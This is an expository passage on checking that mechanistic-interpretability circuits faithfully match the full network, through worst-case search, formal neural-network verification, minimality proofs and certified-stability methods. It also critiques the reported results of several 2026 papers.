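A high percentile is a compromise between the mean and the maximum. If an edge matters on only 2% of pairs, a search based on the mean may drop it. A search based on the maximum or the 99th percentile would detect the loss, but one based on the 95th percentile would not, because it excludes the worst 5% of pairs.

The maximum is hard to compute when there are trillions of pairs. A loop can avoid evaluating all of them for every candidate circuit:

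1. Start with a list of ordinary pairs and a tolerance $\delta$.
2. Find a small circuit that diverges by at most $\delta$ on every pair in the list.
3. Search for a pair on which this circuit diverges by more than $\delta$.
4. If the search finds one, add it to the list and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

Each counterexample is a new pair, because the circuit already passes every pair in the list. The loop must therefore end if the template allows only finitely many pairs. Step 2 always has a solution, since the full model has zero divergence from itself on every pair, but the circuit may grow until it is too large to be useful. If step 3 uses only a random sample or a directed search, the loop can also stop while the circuit still fails on a pair that the search missed.

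For the greater-than template, step 3 could cover every matched pair, since there are at most 92,160. Starting from the full model and trying to remove each of its 32,491 edges once, with all the pairs run every time, would take about 3 billion runs, or three and a half days at 10,000 runs a second. Many checks would finish much sooner if we began with pairs on which earlier candidates had failed. The resulting circuit would match the model within $\delta$ on every prompt from the template.

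Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso reported no results for worst-case discovery, though they thought it might also improve average performance. They were less sure that it could fix every failure, because some failures looked random and might reflect a basic limit on what circuits can explain.

In a related experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the model's mistakes more weight in the search, and the circuits matched more of those mistakes but fewer of the right answers, which is some reason for caution. The maximum would at least count a new failure on an ordinary prompt as heavily as an old one on a rare prompt, but it would also force the circuit to fit pairs that score badly only because the measurement is faulty.

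### Proving agreement over a region

Trying every pair is impossible for indirect object identification, and impossible even in principle for images if pixel values are continuous. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) instead uses neural network verification, which can prove a statement about infinitely many inputs at once.

They define two guarantees. Write $M(z)$ and $C(z, a)$ for the logits of the full model and the circuit, with $a$ as the replacement activity outside the circuit. A circuit is *input-robust* if

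$$\|C(z, a) - M(z)\| \le \delta$$

for every input $z$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of some chosen examples. The replacement activity stays fixed, and in the experiments it is zero. A circuit is *patching-robust* if

$$\|C(x, a(z)) - M(x)\| \le \delta$$

for each chosen example $x$ and every $z$ in a region. Here $a(z)$ is the activity that the components outside the circuit have when the full model runs on $z$. Input robustness therefore varies the clean input, and patching robustness varies the patch input.

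A verifier takes a network, a range of inputs and a description of a bad output, and determines whether any input in the range produces that output. It normally handles one network, but a disagreement involves two, so Hadad and colleagues join the full model and a copy of the circuit into a single network. For input robustness, both halves receive the same input. With ten classes, the joined network has twenty outputs, and the verifier checks whether the two logits for the correct class can differ by more than $\delta$.

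A one-number example shows why joining them helps. Let the full model and the circuit compute

$$M(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1), \qquad C(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x),$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}$ turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves others unchanged. At $x = 1$ they agree exactly. For $x$ between 0.9 and 1.1, the missing term is at most 0.05, so they differ by at most 0.05. If we bounded them separately, we would find $M$ between 0.9 and 1.15 and $C$ between 0.9 and 1.1, and could only conclude that they differ by at most 0.25. Joining them lets the verifier use the fact that both receive the same $x$.

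For patching robustness, the joined network has two inputs, $z$ and $x$. The full model runs on $z$ and passes the activity of the components outside the circuit to the copy, which runs on $x$. This is resample ablation with the patch input free to vary. To prove both guarantees together, Hadad and colleagues use three branches, which compute the patch activity, the full model's answer and the circuit's answer.

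### When removing components gives a minimal circuit

The discovery procedure starts with the full model and tries to remove each component in turn, working backwards from the later layers. It removes a component only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit still satisfies the guarantee. The final circuit is therefore certain to satisfy the guarantee, but may contain components it doesn't need.

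Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network of six components and two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. The output combines the components with exclusive or (XOR), written $\oplus$, which is 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1:

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0.$$

The pairs $v_2, v_3$ and $v_4, v_5$ cancel and $v_6$ is always 0, so the network outputs $x_2$. A removed component contributes 0, and a circuit passes if it outputs $x_2$ for every input. There are several senses in which a passing circuit can be minimal:

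| Kind of minimality | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one component breaks the circuit | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit passes | $v_1$ |

(The paper's own example of a quasi-minimal circuit is $v_1$ to $v_5$, but that circuit is locally minimal too.)

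Removing components one at a time leaves five here, whatever the order, although $v_1$ alone would be enough. The procedure can drop $v_6$, but removing any other component leaves an unmatched partner or loses $x_2$ altogether.

Adding a component can make a passing circuit fail. For example, the circuit $v_1$ passes, but the circuit $v_1, v_2$ outputs $x_2 \oplus x_1$ and fails. A test is *monotonic* if every circuit that contains a passing circuit also passes.

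With a monotonic test, one-at-a-time removal always ends with a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose instead that it returned a circuit $C$ that contained a smaller circuit $C'$ that also passes. Take a component $c$ that is in $C$ but not in $C'$. When the procedure tried to remove $c$, the remaining components included all of $C'$, so by monotonicity they would have passed and the procedure would have removed $c$. This contradicts $c$ being in $C$.

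Ordinary scores aren't monotonic. Adding edges to Wu and colleagues' circuit made its score on one prompt far worse. Hadad and colleagues give conditions under which a verified test is monotonic, meaning that a circuit that passes will still pass when components are added. The circuit must satisfy both guarantees at once, and the patching region must include the whole input region. Any activity that some components have on one input must also be able to occur together with any activity that other components have on another input. An added component responds to the clean input instead of taking a patched value. Under these conditions, its clean value is already among the allowed patch values, so the smaller circuit has already passed that case.

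Read literally, the requirement about combining activity excludes any deep network that does useful work. In a network with several layers, the earlier layers' activity determines the later layers' activity, so the two can be combined freely only if the later components never change. The requirement also fails in the XOR network, where $v_2$ and $v_3$ always have the same value.

We could make the test monotonic by letting each replaced component take any value in a wide enough range, independently of the others, but the test would then be much harder to pass. In the XOR network, $v_1$ alone would fail, because $v_2$ and $v_3$ could take different values and no longer cancel. A circuit would need all of $v_1$ to $v_5$ to pass, so the test would reject the simplest correct account of what the network does. The proofs that the circuits agree with the full model still hold, because they don't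 depend on monotonicity.

Monotonicity would also help find the smallest possible circuit. Suppose that removing component $a$ from the full model breaks the match, and so does removing $b$ and $c$ together. With a monotonic test, every passing circuit must contain $a$ and at least one of $b$ and $c$, so it has at least two components. Hadad and colleagues collect such sets, called blocking sets, and compute the smallest circuit that includes at least one component from each. No passing circuit can have fewer components than this one, so if it passes the test, it is the smallest possible. On 50 single images of handwritten digits, using blocking sets of up to three components, none of the circuits they found was smaller than this lower bound, and some matched it.

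### What the verified circuits look like

Hadad and colleagues experimented on four small networks. One classifies everyday objects (CIFAR-10), one handwritten digits (MNIST) and one traffic signs (GTSRB), while the fourth uses runway images to guide a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). The components were neurons in the digit network and convolutional filters, which detect patterns in an image, in the other three. For each batch of three test images, the researchers found one circuit by checking only those images and another by verifying the region around them. They used 129 batches for traffic signs and 100 for each of the other datasets.

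Every verified circuit was input-robust, which follows from how they built it. Most circuits found by checking only the images were not:

| Dataset | Components in the model | Average size, images only / verified | Robust when checked on images only | Average time to find a verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 612 s |
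| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 180 s |

(The paper gives a total of 31 neurons for MNIST, but the layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34.) Checking only the images took less than a second on average. The percentages exclude the 1% to 5% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time.

The regions are tiny, with no pixel changing by more than 0.01 for the digits or 0.001 for the traffic signs. The circuits fail strikingly close to the images used to find them. But three images are a very small sample, and a baseline that also tried random or adversarial changes to the images might have done much better with far less computation than verification.

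A circuit can also fail the test and still give the right answer. The test limits the change in the right class's logit to 2 for objects and digits and to 5 for traffic signs. Another test on the digits required the right class to stay ahead of the runner-up by at least half the model's original margin. In that test, 73% of the circuits found from the images alone were robust, compared with 19.2% in the main test. But a verified circuit can still differ a lot from the full model. If the other logits stay the same, the change of 5 allowed for traffic signs changes the right class's odds by a factor of about 148.

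The verified circuits get larger as the region grows. When pixels in the digit images could change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the average verified circuit grew from 15.8 neurons to 28.8, or 85% of the network. At that radius, none of the circuits found from the images alone was robust. In the main test on TaxiNet, the verified circuits already contain an average of 6.8 of the 8 filters. The guarantee for such a circuit is sound, but the circuit explains little because it contains most of the network.

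For patching robustness, Hadad and colleagues compared verified circuits with circuits they had found using zero or mean ablation:

| Dataset | Robust, zero ablation | Robust, mean ablation | Average size, zero / mean / verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.1 / 64.1 / 65.6 |
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 20.0 / 19.2 / 17.0 |
| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 32.6 / 33.4 / 34.3 |
| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.8 / 5.4 / 5.4 |

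All the verified circuits passed, and finding one took between 176 and 5,409 seconds on average. The CIFAR-10 percentages are less reliable than the rest because they exclude the 31% of cases in which the verifier timed out.

The verified digit circuits are smaller than the others, even though they satisfy a stronger guarantee. This is probably because components outside the circuit are given activity from images almost identical to the clean one, while zero ablation removes their activity completely. If the region contained only the clean image, even an empty circuit would pass, because every component would keep its normal activity. Consistent with this explanation, the average verified circuit had 11.3 neurons when pixels could change by 0.005 and 23.2 when they could change by 0.05.

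Patching robustness over such a small region is therefore much easier to pass than the matched pairing test used for language models. In matched pairing, the patch input has different names, so the activity outside the circuit no longer carries the right answer. With patches from a small region, that activity still carries nearly all the information needed to recognise the image, so the circuit has to work despite small changes in the rest of the network but doesn't have to do the task alone.

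### Why exact methods stay small

Exact verification is NP-hard even for networks built only from linear steps and ReLUs, so the running time of every known method grows exponentially in the worst case. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs 0, and a verifier may have to check both cases for every unit. The digit network has only 24 hidden units, but joining it to a copy of a circuit gives up to 48 units and as many as $2^{48}$ (about 280 trillion) combinations. In a very small region of inputs, most units can't switch between the two cases, which leaves far fewer combinations to check, but the number rises as the region widens.

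Showing that a circuit fails is much easier than showing that it never does, because one bad input proves failure, while proving that it never fails requires ruling out every input. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) proves a related result about removing input variables, rather than components, from a fixed decision system. If a compact formula describes the system, checking that one variable is unnecessary in every case is coNP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems for which a "no" answer has a short, easily checked proof. The result doesn't carry over directly to neural circuits, though proving that a component is never needed is a similar task.

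Simas also shows that a good result on a sample can be misleading. A classifier reads digit images divided into 16 blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 held-out images, 11 blocks are enough to reproduce all its answers. Reproducing them on all $4^{16}$ possible images, about 4.3 billion, takes 15 blocks. Simas could establish this without testing every image because the classifier is a decision tree. Unlike a transformer, a decision tree explicitly divides the possible images into simple groups, and all images in a group receive the same answer.

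Choosing a circuit takes more computation than checking one. With $n$ components there are $2^n$ possible circuits. Removing components one at a time needs only $n$ checks, and a binary search needs about $\log_2 n$ but guarantees only a quasi-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues take the binary search from Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), a paper on the computational complexity of circuit discovery. They also cite it among the evidence that explanations with formal guarantees are often intractable to compute.

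Current verifiers can't complete even a single check on a model as large as GPT-2 small. Hadad and colleagues say that the best ones handle networks with millions of parameters, but that transformers remain a major challenge. The number of checks is a smaller obstacle. Trying to remove each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges once would take about 17 days if every check used the 45 seconds that Hadad and colleagues usually allowed, which would be feasible.

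Text would also need a different kind of region, because a slightly altered word embedding usually doesn't correspond to any word. A tiny region around "Mary" might contain no other name, while a region large enough to include "Rachel" would also contain countless embeddings that no prompt could produce. Proving agreement throughout the larger region would cover the real names in it, but a circuit could match the model on all those names and still fail the test because the two disagree on embeddings between them.

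### Guarantees that scale to GPT-2

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) has a similar-sounding aim and does work on GPT-2 small, but what it certifies is whether a discovery method would return the same circuit if someone changed a few of the examples used to find it.

They run an existing discovery method 1,000 times, each time deleting every example with a probability $p$. An edge enters the certified circuit if the evidence shows that it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs. They discard edges that appear too inconsistently to settle either way. The decision about an edge is then supposed to withstand up to

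$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

insertions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, where the brackets mean rounding down.

The formula follows from the probability that a run deletes all $r$ changed examples, which is $p^r$. The changes make no difference to such a run, so the share of runs that include an edge can fall by at most $1 - p^r$. If the share was above $\tau$, it stays above one half as long as $p^r \ge 1.5 - \tau$. The image experiments use $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, which gives $r = 1$. Protecting against 59 changes, the largest number reported, requires deleting almost 99% of the examples in each run.

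The argument is too weak to support Anani and colleagues' claim that the certified circuit doesn't change at all. For example, an edge could appear in every run until a new example makes the method drop it whenever that example is present. At $p = 0.6$, the new example survives in 40% of runs, so the edge now appears in only 60%. That is still a majority, but it is below 95%, so this single change removes the edge from the certified circuit.

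Even a perfectly stable circuit can be wrong. A method that returned the same ten edges for every dataset would always pass the stability test, however badly those edges matched the model. The test may even increase the circuit's worst-case error. An edge that matters on only a few prompts will tend to appear only in runs where those prompts are not deleted, so the procedure would discard it, even though the circuit may need it to avoid a rare failure.

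In their language experiments, Anani and colleagues used EAP-IG as the underlying method and scored circuits by their accuracy on the task. On ordinary prompts, both the usual and the certified circuits reached 100% on indirect object identification, a harder version of it, and greater-than. The certified circuits were much smaller, with 12.9% of the edges instead of 30% for indirect object identification and 1% instead of 4% for greater-than. However, accuracy does not measure whether a circuit agrees with the full model. On shifted prompts for the harder task, the certified circuit was 91% accurate and the full model only 79%. If both figures come from the same prompts, the circuit must have disagreed with the model on at least 12% of them.

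Statistical guarantees about a circuit's agreement with the model, such as bounds on a percentile from random sampling, also scale better than exact proofs. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives confidence intervals for how well a causal claim about a model holds under a chosen distribution of interventions, and applies them to indirect object circuits in GPT-2 small. The intervals remain valid if researchers check the results during sampling and stop at any point, or adjust which interventions they sample along the way. But the result depends on the chosen distribution, and a circuit can score well under it while failing on a rare pair of inputs.
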